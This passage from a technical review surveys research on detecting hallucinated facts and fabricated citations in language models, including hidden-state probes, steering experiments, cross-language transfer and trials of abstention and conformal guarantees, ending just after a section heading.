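In a mediation analysis, Zhong and colleagues estimated that the predicted count accounts for 67% of the relationship between citations and errors in Qwen and 52% in Mistral. These shares would be near zero if the predicted count added nothing to the actual count as a guide to errors, so the hidden states contain further information about the risk of error. Interpreting the shares as causal effects requires the strong assumption that nothing else influences both the prediction and the errors, and the fame of a paper's authors could easily influence both.

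Steering provides a more direct test. For each model, the researchers found the direction from its average hidden state on papers it attributed correctly to its average on papers it got wrong. They then pushed the model's hidden states in that direction on 50 papers it normally attributed correctly.

| Intervention | Error rate, Qwen | Error rate, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 36% |
| Five random directions of the same length | 30–48% | 48–52% |
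| Away from correct attribution | 70% | 82% |
| Against the direction that predicts citations | 58% | 64% |

The direction based on correct attribution clearly did more damage than random ones. The evidence for the citation direction is weaker, because it produced error rates only 10 to 12 percentage points (five or six papers out of 50) above those of the most harmful random direction. Random directions raised Qwen's error rate by as much as 38 points, so general disruption of the model accounts for much of the effect.

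Steering in the opposite direction did not help the models name authors they had got wrong. This agrees with Che and Li's finding that raising a known-entity latent doesn't give a model access to more facts. A developer could still use a familiarity signal to decide when the model should search or decline.

### Falling back on a less specific answer

A model that doesn't know a detail can give a less specific answer instead of inventing the detail or refusing. Asked where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born, it could say "Australia" instead of guessing a state. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) tested whether models have the information they would need to do this. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that cooperative speakers give as much information as a conversation needs but assert only what they know.

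They studied Pythia, a series of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The models were trained on a public collection of text called the Pile, so they could check whether names were unfamiliar to the models. They took facts of eight types, such as a person's birthplace or a company's headquarters, and replaced the real names with invented ones from a similar background. In a sample of names for each type, the median real name appeared 112 to 1,989 times in the Pile, depending on the type, and the median invented name appeared at most twice.

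A linear probe at the last token of a name separated real from invented names with an AUROC above 0.90 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. A separate probe, at the token just before the answer, predicted whether the model would give something specific or use a general phrase. This second probe did no better than guessing in early layers but performed well in later ones.

This last probe, if trained on a late layer, could succeed by predicting the first word of the answer. The hidden state at that position determines the next token, and a general phrase often starts with a word such as "a" or "his", while a specific answer starts with a name. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model compared two levels of detail.

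The models overwhelmingly gave specific answers for both real and invented names. Srinivas and colleagues also measured the probability the models assigned to ready-made answers, including correct general ones such as "a region in his country". The smaller models assigned higher probability to the general phrases, but the larger ones assigned higher probability to specific answers, even wrong ones about invented people. Longer introductions to the person strengthened this tendency toward specific answers.

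Pythia models are only pretrained, and in their training text "was born in" usually comes before a place name. They were never rewarded for giving a vaguer but safer answer. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining doesn't teach models to give such answers, but leaves open whether later training could. For identifiers, the equivalent would be to give a paper's title and journal but omit the DOI. That requires a separate signal for each detail, which a probe for invented names doesn't provide.

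### Flagging fabricated details during writing

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score individual details in long answers. They gave each model thousands of prompts on science, medicine, history, law and other subjects, with instructions to include as many names, dates and numbers as possible. About 1,000 of the prompts asked for references. Another 500 asked about landmark US court cases, because models often refused to discuss less famous ones. The legal prompts therefore provide little evidence about less famous cases, where invention may be most common.

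#### Labels from web searches

Claude Sonnet 4 extracted the details from each answer, searched the web for them, and labelled each one as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers instructed it that a detail had to be correct in context, so crediting a real person with someone else's discovery should count as an error. They counted unverifiable details as hallucinated. Labelling one answer cost about 70 cents.

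The researchers checked the labels in two ways. A person independently searched the web and agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. The researchers also reworded passages from Wikipedia and inserted 904 false details. The labelling process caught 81% of these and missed the rest because it didn't extract them. It also wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered details it extracted.

Suppose the process extracts 1,000 details, 200 of them fabricated, and labels all 200 correctly. If it also flags 16% of the 800 correct ones, 128 of the 328 details it labels "hallucinated" are true. True but obscure details are probably the most likely to be flagged wrongly, because a web search may not find them. A probe trained on these labels could learn to flag details for being obscure, and this would raise its test score because the test labels contain the same kind of error.

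#### How the probe works

The probe reads the hidden state **h**ᵢ of each token near the end of the network, 95% of the way through the layers. It calculates

*pᵢ* = σ(**w** · **h**ᵢ + *b*)

where **w** is a list of learned weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The score of a whole detail is the highest score of any of its tokens.

That choice also affects training. In a phrase such as "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, but the label applies to the whole phrase. If the training penalised every low score within it, the probe would learn to flag harmless words such as "born in". Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two penalties:

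loss = (1 − ω) × (sum of token penalties) + ω × (sum of span penalties)

A *span* is the text of one detail. The token penalty compares each token's score with its label and counts tokens inside a span ten times as much as tokens outside. The span penalty uses only the highest score in each span, and equals −ln(highest score) for a fabricated detail and −ln(1 − highest score) for a supported one.

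Suppose the probe gives the three tokens of a fabricated detail scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Before weighting, the token penalties are 2.3, 2.3 and 0.1, which would push up the first two scores. The span penalty is only 0.1, because one high score is enough. If the detail were supported, the same scores would give a span penalty of 2.3. Training starts with ω at 0 so that the probe learns from every token, then raises it to 1 so that the probe focuses on the most informative one.

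In a stronger version, the researchers also trained *adapters*, small sets of extra parameters that change the model's own computations. This improves detection but can alter what the model writes. When the researchers put no limit on the changes to Llama 3.1 8B, a judge preferred the original model's answers. Adding a penalty for departing from the original's word probabilities removed this preference and lowered the AUROC by less than 0.01.

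#### Results

The table gives AUROC values for Llama 3.3 70B. For long answers, the researchers calculated semantic entropy by stopping the answer just before each detail, sampling ten continuations, and measuring how much the continuations differed in meaning.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, original prompts | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
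| Long answers, added medical, legal, citation and biography prompts | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Long answers to health questions, not used in training | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Semantic entropy is inherently less suited to long answers because their continuations can differ even when the model is sure. A biography, for example, can continue with a birthplace, a degree or a prize, all of them true. The trivia test is easier for every method because it includes only questions that the model got right five times out of five or wrong every time.

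Asking the model directly worked much less well. When Obeso and colleagues quoted a sentence from a long answer and asked the model whether it contained a hallucination, the AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.68 for the two Llama models they tested, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for trivia. On long answers, probes trained only on trivia also scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers, so results from short questions are a poor guide to a detector's performance on a report with many references.

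At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported details, the linear probe caught 65% of the hallucinated ones in the original long-answer test, and the version with adapters caught 72%. In an answer with 8 fabricated details and 32 correct ones, the linear probe would flag about five of the fabrications and three of the correct details. Obeso and colleagues consider this performance too unreliable for practical use. They also tried stopping the model when a score rose too high, which is discussed with the abstention trials.

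They give no separate score for citations. Prompts for references make up only a quarter of one test set, and the answers also contain ordinary names and dates. An analysis of Llama 3.1 8B found broadly similar performance across types of detail, but it sorted the details with a standard program that recognises people, dates and organisations and has no category for references or identifiers. The good average results therefore don't show that the probe can detect an invented DOI. The next section describes a probe that failed to transfer to citations.

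#### What the probe detects

The probe probably learned more than which kinds of detail are risky, for example that models invent page numbers more often than countries, because its scores were similar within each type of detail, although the types are broad. It also detected something beyond unfamiliar names, since it separated right from wrong solutions to maths problems without training on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.86 for Llama 3.3 70B.

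A probe can detect fabrication without access to the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues had one model read another's answers and applied the reader's probe. The AUROC was typically only 0.02–0.04 lower than when a model read its own answers. The reader's probe must therefore respond to the text and to what the reader knows about the subject, rather than to the writer's private uncertainty. Larger models were better readers, as one would expect if knowledge helps, though their adapters also had more parameters.

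This makes the probe more like a check against the model's limited knowledge than a monitor of whether the model is guessing. It should work well when a false detail conflicts with something the model has stored. But the model may have stored nothing about a random seven-digit code, so the probe could detect only that the string is unfamiliar and would flag true and false codes alike. Obeso and colleagues also warn that many errors combine real things in a false relationship, which leaves no invented entity for the probe to detect. For example, an author list may name real researchers who didn't write the paper.

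Zhong and colleagues tested detection on such lists by training a probe on the hidden state at the last token of each author name that Qwen and Mistral wrote. The probe separated correct names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.81 for Qwen and 0.82 for Mistral. But only 1,286 of the 48,012 names in Qwen's lists, or 2.7%, were correct. A detector that classified 76% of each group correctly, about what a simpler classifier achieved on average, would accept 977 correct names and 11,214 wrong ones, so only 8% of the accepted names would be correct. An ordinary conversation would contain a larger share of correct names, because the prompt in this test forced the models to answer and most of the papers were obscure.

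## Tests in which internal signals fail

Most of the tests in the previous section grouped all wrong answers together, whether or not the model recognised the entity. Cheang and colleagues separated the two kinds and found that the same detectors worked well on one and poorly on the other.

### Errors that depend on the entity

Researchers gave the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 prompts, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or birth date. They then blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. A large change means the answer depended on what the model associates with that person.

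The threshold is the average change for correct answers. Wrong answers above it are *associated* errors, like "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace in the background section, and those below it are *unassociated* errors, like "Portland" for the unknown Brenda Johnston. The last two columns compare the lowest and highest of three groups of people ranked by Wikipedia page views.

| Answer | Llama | Mistral | Llama, least viewed people | Llama, most viewed people |
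|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 | 5% | 52% |
| Associated error | 1,406 | 1,284 | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated error | 7,381 | 7,655 | 94% | 34% |

Nearly all errors about obscure people were unassociated. Associated errors occurred mainly with popular people, but even in that group, unassociated errors were more than twice as common.

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well several signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. For the three probes, they trained a separate version for each kind. These are the AUROC values for Llama:

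| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Mistral showed the same pattern, with 0.92 and 0.63 for the last-token probe.

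When a model has little information about a person, little reaches the last token, and the hidden state there mostly reflects the wording of the prompt. These states resemble each other, so a probe can learn to recognise them. In associated errors, as in correct answers, plenty of information about the person reaches the last token, and the hidden states in the two cases overlap almost completely. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something and provide little evidence of whether the result is true.

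An average over all errors can hide this failure. About 84% of Llama's errors were unassociated, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 on those and 0.5 on the rest would still score 0.86 overall.

### How the labels shape the result

The sorting rule creates part of the contrast. Suppose that half of the correct answers depend on the name more than average and half depend on it less. Every unassociated error is below average by definition. A detector that measured only dependence on the name, and nothing about truth, would therefore rate all of these errors as more likely to be wrong than half of the correct answers. If the errors were distributed like the below-average correct answers, the detector's AUROC would be 0.75. It would be higher if, as seems likely, many of the errors hardly depend on the name.

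The rule can also help a probe for associated errors, because these are all above the average. A probe that treated strong dependence as a sign of error could reach 0.75 in the same way. The probes for associated errors could have learned this, but the best reached only 0.69. The labels probably inflate the scores for detecting unassociated errors, but they don't explain why probes did so badly on associated ones. To test whether any of that 0.69 comes from detecting truth, one could compare associated errors only with correct answers above the same threshold.

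The result for answer probability is less certain. A confident prediction can change more when the model can't attend to the name, so the rule tends to classify confident errors as associated. This may partly explain why answer probability fails to detect associated errors.

Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels guarantee some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers. As a separate check, they corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last token, which affected the two groups similarly. The test at the name isn't fully independent of the labels, because the name's hidden state influences the answer through the same attention that the sorting rule blocks. Page views are a better check because the labels aren't based on them, and they too separated only the unassociated errors from correct answers.

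An answer can also depend on a person's name without reflecting knowledge about that person. An unfamiliar Japanese name could lead a model to guess a Japanese name for the person's father, and blocking the name would change that guess. Such cases seem rare above the threshold, because only 1% of the answers about the least viewed people were associated errors.

### A rare fact about a famous entity

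Recognising Watson and Crick's paper is no evidence that a model has stored its DOI, so a probe at the paper's name can't be used to check a detail like this. A detector has to use the hidden states where the model writes the digits, and its result depends on how the model gets them wrong.

If the model spreads its probability over many possible digits, blocking attention to the title would hardly change its predictions. The error would then resemble an unassociated one, even though the paper is famous, but the low probabilities would reveal it. If the model instead strongly links the paper to a wrong string, such as the DOI of another famous paper in the same journal, the error would resemble correct recall. Guo and Li's theory adds a third possibility, in which a model with too little memory gives some wrong codes the same confidence as the right one.

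The results for popular people suggest that fame alone doesn't determine the kind of error. They can't show which kind is more common for identifiers, because three of the four questions ask for a relative's name and the fourth asks for a date. The sorting rule would also need changes to work on DOIs, because it compares predictions at the end of the prompt, where the next token of any DOI is likely to be "10". An experimenter would have to repeat the comparison at each later digit.

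### A truth probe that fails on citations

Naboulsi tested citations directly, using Tülu 3 8B, an open model built on Llama 3.1. Naboulsi had planned to use the 70-billion-parameter version, but it didn't fit on the available hardware, and even the 8B model had to run in compressed 4-bit form.

Naboulsi first trained a linear probe to separate true statements from false ones. The 4,026 training statements were made from questions in TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and SciQ, which covers school science. Each question supplied one true and one false statement. The probe's input was the average hidden state over all the tokens of a statement. On 502 held-out statements, the probe on the best layer had an AUROC of 0.947.

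Naboulsi then applied the same probe to 4,587 citations from the model's own answers, about half of them fabricated, this time averaging the hidden states over the tokens of each citation. The AUROC was 0.434, and no other layer did better than 0.528. When Naboulsi shuffled the training labels 20 times, the resulting probes scored between 0.398 and 0.625 on the same citations. The 0.434 is therefore within the range of chance and doesn't mean that the probe had the signal backwards.

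A second probe, trained on half the citations and tested on citations from different questions, scored 0.886. The hidden states therefore contain information about which citations are fabricated, but the probe trained on general statements didn't detect it.

This comparison rules out several explanations for the failure. The two probes used the same model, compression, layer, averaging and type of classifier, so none of these can account for the difference between 0.434 and 0.886. That leaves the training data, which differed in at least three ways:

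- **Who wrote the text.** The statements came from existing question sets, while the model had written the citations itself.
- **What made it false.** A false science statement often conflicts with something the model has stored. Nothing stored need conflict with an invented paper.
- **Its form.** A citation is mostly names, numbers and a title, and looks little like a sentence about science.

The experiment doesn't show which of these matters most, but it does reconcile the failed probe with the more successful detectors in the previous section, which were trained on model-written text, including references and author names.

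#### What the citation probe may have learned

The probe that scored 0.886 may be detecting familiarity. An invented paper is always unfamiliar, while many of the real papers a model cites are well known. Naboulsi tried to rule out a related explanation, that the probe was only detecting difficult questions, by training a second probe to predict difficulty. The second probe scored 0.522 on the same citations. But Naboulsi measured difficulty by how often the base model cited anything in four answers to a question, which is a poor guide to how well known each cited work is.

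As with the detector by Obeso and colleagues, a probe could learn from the labels to detect obscurity rather than fabrication if the AI judge tended to call real but obscure works fabricated. Fabrication may also be more common in some subjects than others. Because the score pools law, medicine and academic research, a probe could then raise its score just by recognising court cases.

More importantly, the test didn't cover the hardest kind of fabrication, a false detail in a reference to a real work. Naboulsi counts such a reference as real even if its year or venue is wrong, so a probe could score 0.886 without being able to detect these errors. Testing whether it can would require a label for each detail, and probably a probe that reads each detail separately, because averaging over a whole citation dilutes the signal from one wrong number.

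### Transfer between datasets and languages

How well a probe detects errors in ordinary trivia also depends on which token it reads. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) found that information about errors is concentrated in the tokens that make an answer right or wrong, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. On trivia questions, a probe on the chat version of Mistral 7B scored 0.85 at the last of these tokens, 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.71 at the end of the answer.

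Orgad and colleagues then trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a general signal for truth, because they replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value, so no score could fall below 0.5. The probes also rarely did better than a baseline that needs no training, the lowest probability the model gave to any token of the answer. The main exceptions were pairs of datasets that call for similar skills. For instance, probes trained on one set of factual questions had some success on another.

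Detection accuracy can depend as much on language as on subject. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) used 772 questions from TruthfulQA in English and in Arabic translation. Its detector is a small neural network that takes as input a model's token probabilities and the changes in its hidden states and attention from layer to layer. The table gives AUROC values for six models, with the training language first.

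| Model | Arabic to Arabic | English to Arabic | English to English | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silma | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Allam | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Ministral | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Aya | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Phi-4-mini's detector did almost as well when the language changed, while Silma's fell below chance in both directions. Aya's worked fairly well on Arabic after training in English, but not on English after training in Arabic. Results also varied when Alansari and colleagues kept the language the same but switched between the translated questions and HalluScore, a set of questions written for Arabic. Aya's detector did better on HalluScore after training on the translated questions (0.86) than after training on HalluScore itself (0.80). Allam's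 fell to 0.44 on the translated questions after training on HalluScore. Each test set has only about 200 questions, so small differences mean little, but a drop from 0.79 to 0.43 is too large to dismiss.

TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, which are frequent in training data, so these numbers don't directly measure how well a detector of invented rare details would transfer. They do suggest that a detector may not work in a language it wasn't tested in. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) similarly found that detectors trained on one subject domain did not generalise to others.

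#### Evidence that broader training helps

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among five types of truth. Probes trained on sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, did not transfer to those types, but a probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one. A single direction can therefore work across domains even when training on one domain fails to find it. Transfer between sycophancy and the five types was better in base models than in chat models, so post-training may make these signals less alike.

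The choice of signal also affects how well a detector works on a new benchmark. *TriLens* (2026) measures how uncertain the model's provisional prediction is at each layer. When its detector was trained on one of four benchmarks and tested on another, its average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.74 for ICR Probe and 0.68 for SAPLMA, two older detectors.

Success on one task doesn't guarantee success on a similar one. *Grounding Probes* (2026) studies an easier problem, whether a text agrees with a supplied source. Probes trained on one collection scored 0.84–0.94 on question answering in another, but only 0.64–0.70 on summaries there, even though the training collection also contained summaries.

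### Errors that a model repeats with confidence

According to the theory section, a model with a strong wrong association should give the same wrong answer each time, and detectors based on disagreement should miss it. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They trained a probe to separate each pattern from all the others.

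| Pattern in 30 answers | AUROC across four models |
|---|---|
| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |
| Right at least half of the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| A right and a wrong answer about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| The same wrong answer at least half of the time | 0.59–0.67 |

Probes detected scattered guessing easily but had difficulty detecting repeated errors. This fits the results of Cheang and colleagues, but it doesn't prove that repeated errors look like correct answers in the hidden states. The hidden states might instead lie on a scale from scattered guesses to reliable recall, with repeated errors in the middle, and a linear probe is bad at picking out a middle group.

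Orgad and colleagues also found evidence that hidden states contain some information about truth even in these cases. They used a probe to choose among the 30 answers. On questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once, the probe's choice was right far more often than the model's usual answer. Part of that gain is automatic, because these questions were chosen for having a wrong usual answer. But the probe also improved accuracy over the whole set of questions, which is hard to explain if hidden states show only that the model is recalling something.

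#### Wrong answers to known questions

A model can confidently give a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, began with trivia questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked the same questions in a different setting, for example after a message from a child who wanted help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model gave a wrong answer.

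Researchers measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and set each threshold where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers had certainty above the threshold, so a system that abstained only when uncertain would still have given them. Chat training made this worse. About 20% of the errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B, and at least 0.9 in the chat version.

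These errors recurred across settings more often than chance would predict. For Llama 3.1 8B on one trivia set, 27% of the confident errors found in either of two settings appeared in both, compared with under 4% for randomly chosen groups of errors. The second setting is a less natural test, however, because it describes a student named Bob who only needs to pass an exam and is better off guessing than leaving a blank. A base model that continues this story with a wrong answer may be correctly predicting what Bob would write.

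Simhi and colleagues studied facts that the models could recall, so rarity can't explain these errors. Their results don't show how often a model is confidently wrong about a rare detail, or that hidden states are useless against confident errors. The published version adds a probe-based method that did better on confident errors than existing methods.

#### Competing associations

*When the Wrong Key Wins* tests detectors on questions from Hu and colleagues that describe a scientist and then rule out a tempting candidate. It focuses on those for which Llama 3.1 8B could supply the relevant facts when asked separately.

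The paper's own detector removes words from the question instead of reading truth from a hidden state. In one example, the model must choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but did not play with a group called the All-Stars. It wrongly chooses Clapton, perhaps because it links him more strongly with the record label. The detector finds the phrase that most affects the choice, removes it, and checks which answer the model prefers given the remaining words. If the original answer was wrong, removing the misleading phrase often makes the model prefer the right one, whereas removing the decisive phrase behind a right answer usually leaves the model undecided.

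| Type of detector | Scientists, facts known | Trivia | Athletes, musicians and buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing words | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Three detectors that read internal states | 0.57–0.73 | 0.73–0.87 | 0.56–0.75 |
| Three measures of uncertainty | 0.52–0.59 | 0.71–0.75 | – |

The last column shows how detectors trained only on scientists scored on new subjects. Semantic entropy scored 0.52 on the scientists, close to chance, as the theory would predict for a stable wrong association. ICR Probe, which averaged 0.74 across benchmarks in the *TriLens* comparison, scored 0.57 on the scientists and 0.56 on the new subjects. A detector that transfers reasonably well between ordinary benchmarks can therefore fail when two strong associations compete.

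The comparison favours the word-removal method, because the method uses both candidate answers and measures the model's preference between them. The method also needs a question with several clues. A request for a paper's DOI has only one clue, the paper itself, and removing it would leave nothing to ask about. Checking the answer against outside evidence does not require several clues. On the full set of scientist questions, a fact-checking program that could read both scientists' profiles scored 0.99, compared with 0.79 for word removal.

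## Trials of abstention

A model abstains reliably if few of the specifics it states are false, it withholds few true ones, and its threshold still works on material that wasn't used to set it. Meeting only one of these conditions is easy, since a model that always replies "I don't know" never states anything false. A trial therefore has to report both accuracy on the questions the model answers and *coverage*, the share of questions it answers (or of details it keeps within an answer).

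How much coverage to give up depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when *p* exceeds *t*, so a model scores best by answering only when its confidence is above *t*. A wrong answer loses 1 point when *t* is 0.5, 3 points when it is 0.75, and 9 points when it is 0.9. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state such a penalty in their instructions, which would remove the reward for guessing.

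The rule works only if *p* matches how often the model is right. A detector's score may match that rate on one mix of questions and be far off on another.

### One detector on common and rare facts

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fabricated citations and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, and a system withholds everything the detector flags. The table shows what happens to 1,000 citations when few are fabricated and when most are.

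| | 5% fabricated | 90% fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citations let through | 5 of 50 | 90 of 900 |
| True citations let through | 855 of 950 | 90 of 100 |
| Coverage | 86% | 18% |
| False share of what gets through | 0.6% | 50% |

In both columns, a citation that the detector doesn't flag has one-ninth the original odds of being false. That reduction is ample when the odds start at 1 to 19. In the right-hand column they start at 9 to 1 and fall only to even, so half of the unflagged citations are still false. To reduce that share to 5% without flagging more true citations, the detector would have to catch about 99.5% of the fabrications.

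The same detector is therefore weakest on the rarest facts, because most candidate answers about them are false. The right-hand column is plausible, since roughly 90% or more of the names were wrong when Zhong and colleagues asked models who wrote papers with at most 128 citations and didn't let the models decline.

The example assumes that the detector catches the same share of fabrications in both columns. It might catch a larger share for rare facts, because most errors about obscure people are unassociated, the kind that probes detect well. It might also wrongly flag more true details there, if it partly responds to obscurity.

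### Stopping an answer when a probe fires

Obeso and colleagues tested whether a probe could improve accuracy by making models abstain. The probe scored each token as a model answered questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. If any token scored above 0.5, they stopped the answer and replaced it with an abstention. For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 28% to 50%, but the share of questions it answered fell from 76% to 19%. The table converts the published rates for all five models into answers per 1,000 questions.

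| Model | Right, no probe | Wrong, no probe | Right, with probe | Wrong, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 81 | 11 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 212 | 549 | 96 | 95 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 55 | 240 | 29 | 47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 544 | 21 | 71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44 | 750 | 13 | 99 |

For Llama 3.3 70B, the probe removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, the probe raises the model's score from −337 to about zero, the same as abstaining on every question. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, abstaining on every question would score higher than using the probe. Lowering the probe's threshold makes the remaining answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them, so another threshold might score higher. Obeso and colleagues consider losing about half of the correct answers impractical.

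A similar probe had flagged 95% of the wrong answers and only 10% of the right ones in the easier trivia test, but the SimpleQA result is probably a better guide to how the method would work in practice.

### A policy trained on the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on the separate contributions of the 16 to 64 components in each model's Commit-Abstain Circuit, instead of relying on the margin those contributions add up to. The network estimates the chance that a question is answerable, and the system abstains when the estimate falls below a threshold set on held-out questions.

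Across ten models and three benchmarks, the share of correct decisions to answer or abstain rose from 69.2% to 81.4%. The share of answerable questions that the system declined fell from 32.0% to 12.7%.

Most of the improvement comes from those recovered answers. The benchmarks contain equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so the published figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions the system answered fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%. A user worried about invented answers would see a much smaller improvement than the headline figure.

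The circuit contributes something. A network of the same size trained on randomly chosen components outside the circuit decided correctly 69.4% of the time, no better than the model's own margin. But restricting the input to the circuit adds only about two points over HaMI, an existing general-purpose detector that reads full hidden states and reached about 79%.

On two benchmarks not used for training, the policy beat the margin for every model, by 6.9 points on average. This suggests that the policy transfers, though the gain is little more than half as large. As noted earlier, the study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions.

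### Training a model to refuse

Instead of attaching a detector, a developer can fine-tune the model to decline to answer. Cheang and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3 8B, one to refuse 1,000 prompts that had produced unassociated errors and the other to refuse 1,000 prompts that had produced associated errors. They also trained both on 1,000 correct answers, which the models were supposed to keep giving. They tested with 200 new prompts of each kind.

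| Trained to refuse | Unassociated errors refused | Associated errors refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unassociated errors | 82% | 28% |
| Associated errors | 23.5% | 33% |

The version that refused 82% of unassociated errors also refused 29.5% of the prompts the original model had answered correctly. It was no more likely to refuse an associated error than a correct answer. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the model's hidden states for the two overlapping, so that training has no consistent pattern to link to refusal.

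If these rates hold for everyone and the answers the model still gives don't change, we can estimate the effect on answers about more and less famous people. For the people with the most Wikipedia page views, 48% of the original answers were wrong, and about 31% of the remaining ones would be. Refusal tuning works best on the kind of error that dominates among the least viewed people, but 83% of the remaining answers about them would still be wrong, down from 95%.

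### Guarantees and their assumptions

*Conformal* methods use a sample of labelled questions to set a threshold with a mathematical guarantee about new ones. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a model's uncertainty score. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled questions and wants the model to answer 30% of future ones. The developer ranks the scores from most to least certain and sets the threshold at the 301st. If the new questions resemble the sample, the chance that the model answers one is between 30% and 30.1%.

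A developer cares more about how many of those answers will be right. Xu and colleagues get a lower bound from Bayes' rule:

share of given answers that are right ≥ (1 − β)/(1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1)) × *c*/*n*

Here *n* is the number of labelled questions, *c* is the number the model answered correctly, 1 − α is the chosen coverage, and 1 − β is roughly the share of correct answers that pass the threshold. If the model answered 400 of the 1,000 questions correctly and 60% of those answers pass, the bound is 0.6/0.301 × 0.4, or just under 80%.

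The formula doesn't improve the detector, so the developer can choose the coverage, but the accuracy still depends on the score. With a random score, only 30% of the right answers would pass, and the bound would be about 40%, the model's ordinary accuracy. The bound also treats *c*/*n*, an estimate from a sample, as the model's true accuracy, so the guarantee is weaker than it looks when there are few labelled questions.

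In earlier work, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues bounded a different quantity, the share of all questions that the model answers incorrectly. A low share can make the model's answers seem more reliable than they are. A model that answers 4% of questions and gets half of those answers wrong has an error rate of only 2% by this measure.

#### What the new questions must have in common with the old

All of this depends on *exchangeability*, which means the labelled questions and the new ones could have come in any order from the same pool. The assumption fails if a developer sets the threshold on typical questions and a user then asks about obscure papers. In the earlier example, a system that had let through 0.6% false citations would let through 50%, and the calculation would not show the increase.

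Xu and colleagues' experiments satisfy the assumption because they repeatedly split each dataset at random into questions for setting the threshold and questions for testing. Their uncertainty score combines token probabilities with how strongly the MLP layers change each hidden state and in what direction. With Gemma 3 4B, the score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.86 on six datasets. On simple questions about Wikidata facts, its AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.73 for the next-best method. On average across the datasets, 75% of the answers the system gave were right. Those are good results for a small model, but a guarantee that still holds when a quarter of the answers are wrong is too weak for a reference list.

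No choice of score can avoid abstaining when a model is usually wrong. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites a result by Kotte that, if a model's ordinary error rate is μ and the target is a lower rate α, a method that makes no assumptions about how questions are distributed must abstain on at least this share of them:

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

If a model gets 90% of questions about obscure facts wrong, it must abstain on at least 89% of them to bring the error rate among its remaining answers down to 5%. Reaching that minimum takes a perfect detector, which keeps every right answer and lets through only as many wrong ones as the target allows. With a detector that makes errors, the model has to abstain more.

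A related method by Mohri and Hashimoto removes individual claims from an answer until the rest is factual with a chosen probability. This suits references better than refusing the whole question, since a system could keep a title and drop its DOI. The method still needs a score for each claim, and labelled examples that resemble the claims it will be used on.

### Probe scores as a training reward

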